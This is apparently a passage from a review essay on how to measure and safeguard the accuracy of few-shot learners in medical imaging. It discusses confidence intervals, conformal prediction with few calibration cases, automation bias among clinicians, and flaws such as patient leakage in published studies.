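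The measured benefit so far is modest. Fogliato and colleagues tested the method mainly on language models answering multiple-choice questions on many topics. It lowered the squared error by about 30% on average compared with using each topic's own questions alone, equivalent to having 1.4 times as many labels. When every topic had exactly ten questions, the typical reduction was 19%, equivalent to having about twelve questions. Intervals became about 20% narrower.

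Those intervals have a weaker guarantee than ordinary ones because they capture the true accuracy 95% of the time on average across tasks, not for each task. They could contain the true accuracy for 95 ordinary diseases, miss it for five unusual ones, and still meet this standard. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who overlook this may draw unsupported conclusions. The risk is serious for a few-shot learner because a rare disease is likely to be one of the unusual tasks.

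### Borrowing from unlabelled cases

Unlabelled scans also contain some information about errors. In the worked example from the first section, someone who plotted a thousand unlabelled scores would see two humps, one around 3 and one around 8, and could work out from their shapes that about 0.6% of cases fall on the wrong side of the boundary. A few labels are enough to show which class each hump represents.

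*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method that uses the scores of several classifiers at once. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 points for the next-best method. Estimates from the 20 labels alone had 5.6 times as much error. That ratio fell to 3.0 with 50 labels and 1.6 with 100. The method also had less error than labels alone when estimating accuracy separately for groups of hospital patients by age, sex and race.

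This is the most encouraging result on the question, since most hospitals could get 20 labels and a thousand unlabelled cases. But Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method with ordinary classifiers on health records, text and molecules. Few-shot learners for medical images could be harder, because the method needs several classifiers that make different mistakes, and a hospital's few-shot learners may all come from the same pre-trained model. If they all score early disease around 3, like healthy tissue, the early cases fall in the healthy hump, and the estimate stays at 0.6% however many patients the model misses. The labelled cases would reveal this only if they happened to include early disease.

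Prediction-powered inference uses a second model to grade the learner's answers on thousands of unlabelled cases, then corrects for that model's mistakes using a few cases that an expert also grades. Suppose the second model marks 85% of all answers correct. On the cases the expert also graded, the model marks 90% correct and the expert marks 80%. The model appears to overestimate accuracy by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 75%.

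The correction is only as good as the expert's few labels. A popular version uses those labels twice, once to correct the second model's grades and once to decide how much weight to give them. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this version improves on labels alone only when there are enough labels, although its inventors had written that it always does. For bell-shaped data, the correlation between the model's grades and the true ones must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.58 with five labels and 0.24 with twenty. In an experiment on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, the method needed between 10 and 20 labels before it began to help, depending on the version. At 20 labels, the intervals from one version captured the true value only 87% of the time.

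In a simplified example, *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) gets the smallest error by combining machine-made grades with results from related problems. This result also assumes that the related problems are informative about the new one.

The testing view has the stronger argument for now. A support set of 25 images can't measure the error rate of the model trained on it, and every method that does better relies on an assumption about other tasks or cases. These assumptions are reasonable for common diseases but hard to check for rare ones, because checking them requires labels that the hospital doesn't have.

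### Why published intervals look so narrow

Few-shot papers often report accuracy to within half a percentage point, partly because the interval is for an average over hundreds of tasks. Even for that average, the interval is often too narrow.

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oops, I Sampled It Again* why the usual confidence interval for a few-shot benchmark doesn't cover what would happen with new images. A typical benchmark has 600 tasks, each with five classes, five support images per class and fifteen query images per class. Each task therefore uses 100 images, or 60,000 in all, but one popular collection of textures has only 840 test images, so each image appears in about 71 tasks. The usual formula treats the tasks as independent, and the resulting interval covers only what would happen if someone drew new tasks from the same 840 images.

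Lafargue and colleagues measured the difference by drawing tasks without using any image twice. The table shows their results for CLIP with a simple classifier.

| Dataset | Images | Images reused | No image reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6% ± 0.52 | 84.0% ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8% ± 0.85 | 69.9% ± 5.59 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 83.0% ± 0.87 | 77.0% ± 0.92 |
| Sketches | 7.7 million | 75.8% ± 0.66 | 75.5% ± 0.36 |

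On the textures, the interval is almost nine times as wide when no image is reused across tasks, because 840 images are enough for only eight separate tasks. On the sketches, the interval is narrower without reuse, because millions of images allow far more than 600 tasks. Averaged over all the datasets and models in the comparison, the intervals without reuse were about four times as wide. Medical collections are often small, so reusing their images is likely to make the intervals too narrow.

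Some conclusions about which method is better also changed. Lafargue and colleagues recommend comparing two methods on the same tasks, since a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. On the traffic signs, doing this reversed one comparison, which had favoured a second pre-trained model, DINO, over CLIP. Using the same tasks makes rankings more reliable, but it doesn't help measure how often a single model is wrong.

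Even the wider intervals apply only to average accuracy across tasks. On the textures, an interval of ±0.52 points over 600 tasks implies that the measured accuracy on one new task could easily be 13 points above or below the average, partly by chance, because each task is scored on only 75 query images.

### Intervals in medical imaging research

Medical imaging papers rarely give confidence intervals. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, audited all 221 papers on outlining structures in images from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of these, 54.8% reported nothing about how much performance varied, and only one gave a confidence interval. Yet 83.3% claimed to beat the best existing methods.

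The auditors then reconstructed the missing intervals. They had found in data from an earlier competition that they could use a model's average score to estimate how much its scores vary across images, and they checked this on 56 other competitions. In the 77 papers with enough information, the best method's interval had a median width of 0.03 on the overlap score, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the best method's interval.

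Most of these papers were probably not about few-shot learning, and they had test sets. Their confidence intervals leave out the variation that comes from the choice of training examples, which is small for a model trained on thousands of images but large for one adapted on five. Researchers in this field seldom report even the uncertainty they could easily calculate, so they are unlikely to have measured this variation, which is harder to estimate.

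A confidence interval can be unreliable if the method used to calculate it doesn't suit the size of the test set. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked the common methods on 24 medical imaging tasks, half classification and half outlining, with 19 trained models for each type. They drew many small test sets from real data and counted how often each interval contained the true performance. The number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand.

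The number of cases needed depended strongly on the metric. A score that weights every class equally takes more cases to measure than one that weights every patient equally, presumably because it depends heavily on the few patients in the rarest class. For rare diseases, the score that weights classes equally is usually more relevant.

André and colleagues also warn about confidence intervals that shrink to a single point, which bootstrapping can produce from a small test. If a model gets all five of five cases right, every resampled test also has a perfect score, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. The zero-failure limit for the same test allows an error rate of up to 45%. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies seeking approval for medical devices with AI, but a company could meet that requirement with a very misleading interval.

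### Checking the estimates against large tests

Researchers could test how far to rely on borrowed estimates by using tasks where the error rate can be measured on hidden cases. They would collect about 200 medical tasks, each with a few thousand labelled cases from hospitals that contributed no pre-training data. Half would resemble tasks with published results, and half would be unfamiliar, with unusual diseases or new scanners. For each task, a team would receive five labelled images per class and a thousand unlabelled ones, adapt a model, and commit to a 95% interval for its error rate, both overall and for the most dangerous class. The organisers would then test the model on the hidden cases.

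A hundred tasks of each kind would be enough to tell intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time from those that contain it 85% of the time. The organisers would have to score the unfamiliar tasks separately, since good results on familiar tasks could otherwise hide bad results on unfamiliar ones. They would also have to score the intervals' width, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true value.

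For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, a test on 25 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 points either way. If borrowed estimates were correct to within 5 points on 95 of the 100 unfamiliar tasks, they would be about as precise as a test on 140 cases, and supporters of the pre-training view would have a strong answer to the objection that nobody has tested the model. If the estimates were this accurate only on the familiar tasks, a hospital could use them for a common disease but would still have to collect test cases for a rare one.

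## Whether errors can be flagged and caught by a person

A hospital may be able to catch its model's wrong answers one by one, as the safeguards view assumes, even if it can't measure how often the model is wrong.

### Confidence and guarantees

The easiest warning to get is the model's own probability. A clinic could accept every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 95% and send the other cases to a doctor. This rule works if the model is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a 95% probability are right 95% of the time. Ordinary training doesn't ensure calibration. In the worked example from the first section, the formula gave 99.3% to a case half a point from the boundary, and a single wrong label made it give 97% to the opposite answer. Zhu adds that modern networks tend to be overconfident and that their calibration gets worse when the images change.

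Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, tested using the model's probabilities directly. For each case, they listed the most likely of ten classes until the probabilities added up to 80%. If the probabilities were accurate, about 80% of the lists would include the right class, but 88% did for photographs and 97% for sentences. The lists happened to miss the right class less often than expected, which is safer than missing it more often, but a clinic would need a large labelled test to find that out.

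Conformal prediction, the technique behind the short lists of diagnoses in earlier sections, guarantees a level of coverage, which is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer. This guarantee holds however poor the probabilities are.

### From calibration cases to a list of answers

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that played no part in adapting the model. For each of these $n$ calibration cases, the developers compute a score for how badly the right answer fits, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take as their threshold the score at position

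$$k = \lceil (n+1)\,\gamma \rceil,$$

where $\gamma$ is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, they compute the score of every possible answer and list the answers that score no higher than the threshold.

In the worked example, class A averages 3 and class B averages 8, and the distance from a class average can serve as the score. Suppose the team has nine calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. Then $k = 9$, so the threshold is the largest of the nine distances, say 2.6. A new case at 6 is 3 from A's average and 2 from B's, so its list contains only B. A case at 5.5 is 2.5 from both, so its list contains both. A case at 12 is more than 2.6 from both, so its list is empty, which is a good reason to ask a person.

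If the nine calibration cases and the new case are interchangeable, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest score, so the new case has it one time in ten. The other nine times, its right answer scores no higher than the threshold and is on the list. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, since a worse model's larger scores raise the threshold.

It relies on the cases being interchangeable (exchangeable, in statistical terms), and a change of scanner breaks that assumption. Suppose scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1. A large calibration set from the old scanner would put the 90% threshold at about 1.64. If a new scanner added 2 to every score, the lists would contain the right answer only 36% of the time, and the output would not reveal the drop.

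### How few calibration cases are enough

The position $k$ can't be larger than the number of calibration cases. With eight cases and a 90% target, $k$ would be 9, so no threshold exists and the list has to contain every possible answer. Such a list still meets the guarantee, but it is useless. Avoiding this takes at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95%, and 99 for 99%.

The 90% guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, and the hospital has only one. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes how the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another. For independent cases, it follows a Beta($k$, $n+1-k$) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With 20 cases and a 90% target, this is Beta(19, 2). The mean coverage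 is then 90.5%, but the true coverage has a 39% chance of being below 90% and a 7% chance of being below 80%.

| Calibration cases (90% target) | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | 18% | 7% |
| 30 | 15% | 4% |
| 100 | 6% | 0.2% |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in engineering, where a model may have very few test points for one region of an aircraft. It proposes a guarantee about the single system in use instead of the average over calibration sets. A simple way to get a guarantee of this kind is to set the threshold at the largest calibration score. With $n$ calibration cases, the probability that true coverage is below 90% is then $0.9^n$, which falls under 5% at 29 cases.

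The zero-failure limit in the previous section uses the same arithmetic, but here a poor model can also benefit. A model that is right 60% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake in 29 test cases, but its lists can still have 90% coverage if they are longer. This supports the safeguards view's premise that checking a safeguard can take fewer labels than checking the learner. However, 29 labels are more than the 25 in a 5-way 5-shot support set.

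### Using the same labels twice

A team with only one small set of labels can't simply use it both to adapt the model and to calibrate it, because the threshold comes out too tight, as described in the first section.

In *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer*, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested a remedy on nine medical datasets, using an average of 16 labelled images per class and 100 random draws of the labels. Calibrating the unadapted models produced lists with an average of 4.00 diagnoses, which contained the correct diagnosis 89.4% of the time, against a target of 90%.

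Their remedy adapts the model without telling it which image has which label. It pools the calibration images with the new, unlabelled ones and adjusts the class prototypes until the model's predictions on the whole pool are more decisive. It uses the labels only for the proportion of each class, which the predictions must approximately match. Because the calibration images and the new ones go through the same process, they remain close to interchangeable. Coverage was 89.8%, and the average list shrank from 4.00 diagnoses to 3.30. A rival method's lists averaged 2.16 diagnoses, but they contained the right one only 72.6% of the time.

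The tasks had 4 to 19 classes, so 16 labels per class meant 64 to about 300 calibration cases. A clinic has far fewer cases of a rare disease, but the lists also got shorter with eight labels per class.

The same group's other method, full conformal adaptation, uses the labels for both jobs and refits the classifier for every candidate answer. In the worked example, the support examples are 2, 3 and 4 for A and 7, 8 and 9 for B, and a new case scores 6. If it belongs to A, A's average becomes 3.75. The new case is 2.25 from that average, further than any of the six support examples is from its own class average, so it looks out of place. If it belongs to B, B's average becomes 7.5, and the new case is 1.5 away, the same as the example at 9. With an 80% target, the list would contain only B. Using the labels for both jobs is legitimate because the new case helps to form the average in the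 same way as the support examples do, so under the right answer it has no disadvantage against them.

With 16 labels per class, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that this method shortened the lists by nearly 27% compared with calibrating the unadapted models. It requires one fit per image and class, which took 30 milliseconds per image on a 16-class task with their fast classifier and 2.8 seconds with an ordinary one. On several datasets, including prostate cancer grading, every method missed the coverage target. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute this to differences between the calibration and test patients and to the balanced support set, which doesn't match the frequency of diseases in the clinic.

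### Borrowing a threshold

A supporter of the pre-training view might suggest taking the threshold from other tasks. Fisch and colleagues trained a second model to predict the threshold for a new task from its few labelled examples and a score for how badly each one fits when it is left out. The method uses a further group of tasks to measure how far off these predictions tend to be, and corrects for that.

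The test used photographs from ten classes, with 16 examples of each and a separate threshold for every class. For a 95% target, the ordinary method always listed all ten classes, because it can't rule any out with fewer than 19 calibration cases per class. The borrowed threshold cut the lists to an average of 3.80 classes and reached 95% coverage. For a 90% target, it cut the average from 4.22 classes to 2.85.

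This is a large gain, but the guarantee now averages over tasks as well as cases, and it assumes that the new task is drawn at random from the same family as the old ones. Like the borrowed accuracy estimates in the previous section, it can therefore hold on average and still fail on unusual tasks.

### Rare diseases on the list

Averaging over patients also hides errors. If 5% of patients have a disease, a system that lists only "healthy" for every patient has 95% coverage but misses everyone with the disease.

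*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) found a milder version of this in skin images. Four pre-trained models were calibrated on one image collection and tested on two others. In one case, a recent conformal method had 96.4% coverage overall but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. A standard method with the same model had 91.2% coverage overall and 19.5% for the worst class. The worst class varied with the model and the image collection, and it wasn't always rare in the calibration data, so a hospital couldn't solve the problem just by adding protection for its rarest diseases.

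Their remedy uses one set of labelled cases to find the classes with poor coverage, and another set to choose a separate threshold for each of those classes. It raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. On the first outside collection, coverage for the worst class averaged 97.0% across the four models. But the average list contained 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses, and the system passed another 13.2% of cases to a person. On the second collection, made up of ordinary clinical photographs, the average list contained 4.99 of five diagnoses. Akhtar and Tanveer accept that such lists are nearly useless. They conclude that no calibration method can separate diseases that the model's embeddings mix together.

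The method also needs several separate sets of labelled cases, so it isn't a few-shot method. If a protected class has fewer than 19 calibration cases, it has no 95% threshold, and the disease goes on every patient's list, which is safe but doesn't help the doctor work out who has it.

The system passes an image to a person when the image looks too unlike the reference images. It deferred 22.6% of cases on average across all the models and both collections. When Akhtar and Tanveer removed the check for unfamiliar images, the system deferred no cases, and coverage on the cases it kept rose only from 99.4% to 99.5%. The lists were so long that coverage had little room to improve, but the images that looked strange don't seem to have been the ones the system got wrong.

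A hospital might accept every list with a single diagnosis and send the longer lists to a doctor. But the 90% coverage guarantee applies to all the lists together, not to the single-diagnosis lists on their own. Suppose 100 patients get lists, half with one diagnosis and half with three, and 90 of the lists include the correct diagnosis. If all ten errors are in the single-diagnosis lists, the error rate is 20% for the 50 patients whose diagnosis no doctor checks.

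### Steady answers that don't depend on the image

Another popular warning sign is a model changing its answer when somebody rewords the question, and a doctor should look at those cases. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) show in *Consistent but Dangerous* that consistent answers may still need review, because a model can be perfectly consistent without using the image.

Researchers asked five versions of medical vision-language models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the image showed an enlarged heart. They reworded each question several times, then asked it again with no image. On a Spanish collection, rewording changed one model's answer in only 1.5% of cases. But in the other 98.5%, the model gave the same answer without the X-ray. The right answer was "yes" for 81% of the questions in this collection, so a model could score well by always answering "yes".

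Training for consistency made this problem worse. On a second collection with as many "no" answers as "yes", fine-tuning one model to ignore rewording reduced how often rewording changed its answer, from 42.9% of cases to 4.1%. But the share of answers that stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. The collection had only 98 cases, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

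Low confidence is a poor way to find the answers the model gives without using the X-ray, because the model usually has higher confidence in them than in answers that change when the question is reworded. A rule that refers low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore tend to refer the cases in which the model used the X-ray and miss those in which it didn't. Many of the answers that didn't change with rewording were right, because the most common answer is usually right, but patients whose X-rays differ from the usual pattern are at risk.

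Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend running each question once without the image, which takes little compute and needs no labels. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the X-ray, since the image may have confirmed what was already likely. In the most extreme case, removing the image shifted the model's probabilities, but not enough to change the answers. The check is still a good one for a hospital to run before adapting a model of this kind.

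### Which errors are worth a clinician's time

Zhu's framework starts from how much attention a system needs from clinicians. It separates the number of support images, $K$, from a budget $B$ of that attention, which might be measured in minutes, interruptions or the area of an outline that the clinician redraws. Papers often conflate the two. A system that learned from one labelled image but needs twenty corrections on every scan hasn't saved a hospital much work, and Zhu argues that it hasn't solved a few-shot problem at all. Clinician attention in effect adds a fifth column to the table of data quantities in the first section.

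For each scan, the system can accept its own outline, ask the clinician a question, or hand over the whole case. Zhu's main idea is that this choice should depend on both how likely the outline is to be wrong and whether an answer could fix it. A click carries only a few bits of information, which can be enough to choose between two plausible outlines but not to describe unfamiliar anatomy. Zhu calls the acceptable outlines that the system could reach with its remaining budget the correctable set. If this set is empty, no question is worth asking, and the system should hand over the case unless its outline is already good enough.

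To illustrate the rule, suppose accepting an outline has an expected harm of 4 units, full review imposes a burden equal to 6, and a click imposes a burden equal to 0.5. If the click has an even chance of reducing the expected harm to 1 and otherwise changes nothing, the expected harm after it is 2.5. The click's net benefit is $4 - 2.5 - 0.5 = 1$ unit, so the system should ask for it. If no click can help, asking results in a net loss of 0.5. The calculation goes wrong if the system overestimates how much a click helps, so Zhu makes correctability a separate test instead of relying on expected value alone.

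Nobody can compute the correctable set directly without knowing the right outline. Zhu proposes to estimate the chance that the set is non-empty, using a model trained on simulated corrections. This may be easier than estimating accuracy, since it only requires judging whether corrections could produce a good outline, not finding the right one. It also differs from accuracy because a badly wrong outline can need only one click to fix, while a nearly right one can be impossible to settle when specialists disagree about the boundary.

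The framework has no experimental results yet, but Zhu describes an inexpensive pilot study that could refute it. Researchers would take existing scans and a fixed model that responds to clicks, simulate many sequences of corrections, and record whether any of them led to an acceptable outline. They would train the estimator on data from some hospitals or scanners and test it on data from others. The framework fails if, on the test data, the estimator does no better than chance or a simple prediction of outline quality. It also fails if removing the correctability test does not change the system's decisions.

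Zhu proposes six untested hypotheses, ordered by how they depend on each other. The first two are that combining several kinds of risk estimate improves the decision to accept, ask or hand over, and that correctability can be estimated at new sites. If either is false, there is no point in testing whether well-chosen questions save clinicians time. The other three would be worth testing only after that. They are that correcting one slice of a scan improves the other slices, that lessons from corrections carry over to later patients, and that the system can safely adjust to individual clinicians.

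The hypothesis about later patients is the most interesting for rare diseases. A hospital may see a particular rare condition only once or twice, too few cases to learn from. But the same kinds of mistake, such as an outline that spills into a bright neighbouring structure, recur across diseases. A system could learn from common cases how clinicians correct each kind of mistake, then apply that to a disease it has never encountered. Zhu would add a correction pattern to the shared memory only after several readers had made it independently, so that one doctor's habits don't affect everybody's patients.

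In the earlier experiment by Gehad and colleagues, warnings of poor outlines based on a single example were little better than guesses. That gives some reason to doubt the base of this structure. But Gehad and colleagues predicted how good the outlines were, not whether they could be corrected, so the result doesn't settle Zhu's question.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A warning, however accurate, is useless if the person who receives it still accepts the machine's answer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. None of the studies below used a few-shot learner, but people should respond to one in much the same way.

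In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 American physicians read 750 ultrasound images, once alone and once with software that looks for eight kinds of abnormality. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. With the software, physicians found 88.5% of the abnormalities, up from 54.2%, and had fewer false alarms. The software disagreed with the expert panel in 12% of cases. Physicians accepted 70% of the software's misses and 76% of its false alarms.

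These physicians caught 30% of the software's misses and 24% of its false alarms, far below the 95% of errors that the safeguard caught in the second section's example. They would have made some of the same mistakes without the software, since they missed nearly half of the abnormalities on their own. But they were a weak check on it, and the improvement came mostly because the software was right more often than they were.

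*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
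|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong. But it is quite plausible that a few-shot learner would be wrong in 30% of difficult cases, and that a run of good answers at the start would win the doctors' trust.

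Other studies find smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct estimate was about 7%, and the advice improved performance overall. This figure is much lower than Morisset's partly because it counts only cases in which the expert had been right alone, whereas Morisset and colleagues counted every software error, including those the physician would have made anyway.

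Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates worse. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's number influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Doctors with more experience relied on the AI's number less. Experience mattered even more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

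Some evidence suggests that a human reviewer can catch AI errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a colleague. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

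The study that comes closest to testing AI on a rare disease is *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which included children with brittle bone disease. In 86 cases, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them, which suggests that radiologists who disagree with an AI tool on an unusual disease are usually right. But this count leaves out the AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught.

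Warning doctors in general terms doesn't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI help led to missed cancers and that young pathologists were most at risk. It suggests showing a confidence measure with each answer, which could help with errors the model is unsure of but could do harm with the steady, confident answers that Sadanandan and Behzadan describe.

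A list of diagnoses might encourage more thought than a single answer, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best way for a person to use such a list "underdefined". The coverage guarantee applies to the list, not to the doctor's choice from it. If the lists contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, a doctor who always chooses from them can be right at most 90% of the time. A doctor who is right 95% of the time alone would therefore do worse by always following the lists. Going outside the list whenever it looks wrong avoids that limit, but the outcome then depends on the doctor's judgement rather than the guarantee.

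Results from reading rooms are weak evidence about faster settings. The physicians in the ultrasound study took 23 seconds per image with the software, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 640 metres in that time. Remote assistants can also make mistakes, as one did when helping a driverless car at a school bus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so each system would need its own test.

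As the safeguards view holds, a system can be safer than the model inside it, and doctors with AI help often do better than doctors alone. But this evidence doesn't support counting on a person to catch most of the model's errors. Automatic warnings are also least reliable on rare classes and new equipment, where they matter most for few-shot learners.

### A trial of the whole system

A trial could test the model's warnings together with the clinicians who use them. Researchers would adapt a model with five labelled images per class, calibrate it on 30 separate cases, and have clinicians read several hundred new ones. One group of clinicians would see only the image, another would also see the model's single answer, and a third would see a list of possible diagnoses, with any case the system can't narrow down referred to the clinician. The trial should use the model's own errors at their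 natural rate, since clinicians may behave differently when researchers plant a mistake in every third case.

The trial would need many cases of the most dangerous disease. To distinguish a system in which clinicians catch 90% of errors from one in which they catch 70%, each group would need about 60 errors. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases of the disease, that requires 300 cases per group, although clinicians in different groups could read the same ones. A common disease would again have to stand in for a rare one. The researchers should also repeat the trial with several calibration sets, because one lucky set of 30 could make the lists look much more reliable than they would be at most hospitals.

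Hospitals already have clinicians, so the system would have to miss fewer cases of the dangerous disease than clinicians do alone. If it did, and clinicians caught at least nine in ten of the model's errors, and most lists were short enough to save them work, the safeguards view would have strong support. If clinicians accepted most of the errors on ordinary-looking images, adding a person wouldn't justify relying on an untested model. If they caught the errors only because the system sent them nearly every case, a hospital would do as well without the model.

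## The record in medical imaging

Few-shot learners for medical images are still far from a trial of this kind. Most research is on segmentation, or outlining structures in images. Other work is on grading diseases such as diabetic eye disease, or distinguishing rare cancers and skin conditions. Researchers usually test on stored images with known answers, so the results don't affect anyone's treatment. Few-shot learning has come closest to clinical use in radiotherapy, where some hospitals retrain commercial outlining software on their own scans, though they use dozens of scans rather than a handful.

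### Eighty studies up to 2023

Pachetti and Colantonio (2023) reviewed 80 studies of few-shot learning in medical imaging, published from 2018 to 2023. Fifty covered segmentation, 27 covered classification and six covered registration, which means aligning one scan with another. A few studies covered more than one of these.

The learners did well on several large structures. Their average overlap score across studies was 0.88 for the left ventricle of the heart and 0.89 for the ascending aorta. The lowest average was 0.42, for the prostate, but it came from a single study. Another study reported 0.85 for the central part of the prostate and 0.57 for the outer part.

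Classification results varied more. Accuracy on skin diseases averaged 82%, but the one study of liver disease reached only 61%. For lung diseases, the area under the curve averaged 69%. One lung model found only 49% of cases on average after five examples of each disease. All these averages are probably too high, because Pachetti and Colantonio took the best result from each study.

They also rated each study's risk of bias with PROBAST, a standard checklist that covers participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Their tables show that 63 of the 80 studies passed and 17 were at high risk, all because of their analysis.

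That verdict seems lenient, since 14 of the 27 classification studies and 13 of the 50 segmentation studies did not check robustness. The most common check was an ablation, in which researchers remove part of a method to see how much it contributes. An ablation helps explain a score, but it can't show whether the score would hold with other examples or other patients. Cross-validation varies the images, but only 16 segmentation studies and two classification studies used it. The review's categories of robustness check don't include testing at another hospital.

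The review is also weak evidence about today's models. Thirty-three of the segmentation studies and 12 of the classification studies used no pre-training, so their poor results don't count against the pre-training view.

*Few-Shot Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Dissanayake, George and colleagues, 2026) covers work up to early 2025, including foundation models. It also compares several medical and general models directly, but describes the results as preliminary. Its directions for future research include generalisation and the rapid adaptation of foundation models, the two abilities a hospital would most need.

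### The same patient in training and test data

*Addressing Data Scarcity in Dermatology* (Van Hauten, Hunafa and Jatmiko, 2026) reviews 16 few-shot studies of skin disease from 2020 to 2025. Most used dermoscopy, which magnifies structures just below the skin's surface. Only seven of the 16 explicitly kept all of a patient's images together in either the training data or the test data. The others may have had patient leakage, in which a model is trained on one image of a patient and tested on another image of the same patient.

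A small example shows how much leakage can inflate a score. Suppose a collection has 40 photographs of each of two skin diseases, and each set of 40 comes from ten patients with four photographs each. A learner gets five random photographs of each disease as its support set, and researchers test it on the rest. For any test photograph, there is a 35% chance that the support set includes another photograph of the same patient. Suppose the model always gets those cases right, because it matches the patient's skin and the lighting, and gets 60% of the other cases right. Its measured accuracy is then

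$$0.35 \times 100\% + 0.65 \times 60\% = 74\%.$$

On new patients, it would be right only 60% of the time.

If the 40 photographs of each disease instead come from four patients with ten photographs each, the chance of a match rises to 75% and the measured accuracy to 90%, although the model is no better. A collection is likely to have fewer patients with rarer diseases, so leakage may inflate scores most for the diseases that few-shot learning is meant to help with.

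Larger collections have the same problem if each patient has many images. One colon collection has 10,009 images from only 396 patients, or about 25 each. If researchers trained on a random fifth of the images, more than 99% of the test images would come from a patient who was also in the training data. Researchers can easily prevent this by dividing the patients into training and test groups before they divide the images.

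Van Hauten and colleagues found nine studies that didn't clearly rule out leakage, though they describe leakage itself as frequent. Only about 20% of the studies they reviewed trained on one dataset and tested on another. One method in the review, given five examples per class, chose correctly among four skin diseases 86.7% of the time on ordinary clinical photographs. On a dermoscopy collection, it chose correctly between two diseases only 67.1% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

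Three of the 16 studies, or 19%, had public code, though the review's figures are inconsistent. It gives the share as 6.25% in one place, and its table marks four studies as having public code. Even if four is right, other researchers can't rerun the code of three quarters of the studies.

### Results from a single run

Some recent papers still report very little about how much their results might vary. In October 2025, *Structured Output Regularization* tested a new way of adapting pre-trained networks on three medical tasks: finding lesions in colon tissue, grading diabetic eye disease, and judging from photographs whether infants had high levels of bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice. The researchers repeated an experiment on artificial images 100 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, but ran each medical experiment only once.

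They report that their method gave the best result in 8 of 12 cases. Three of those eight had no rival result, so the method beat a rival in five of the nine cases that allowed a comparison. One of the five was jaundice, where it scored 61.8% and its rival 59.5%. In the repeated draws by Kang and colleagues described earlier, one method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points with four examples per class. A gap of 2.3 points from one run could easily be due to which infants were in the support set. The rival's score also probably came from a different set of infants. The gap on colon tissue was much larger, at 93.9% against 82.0%, so luck is a less likely explanation.

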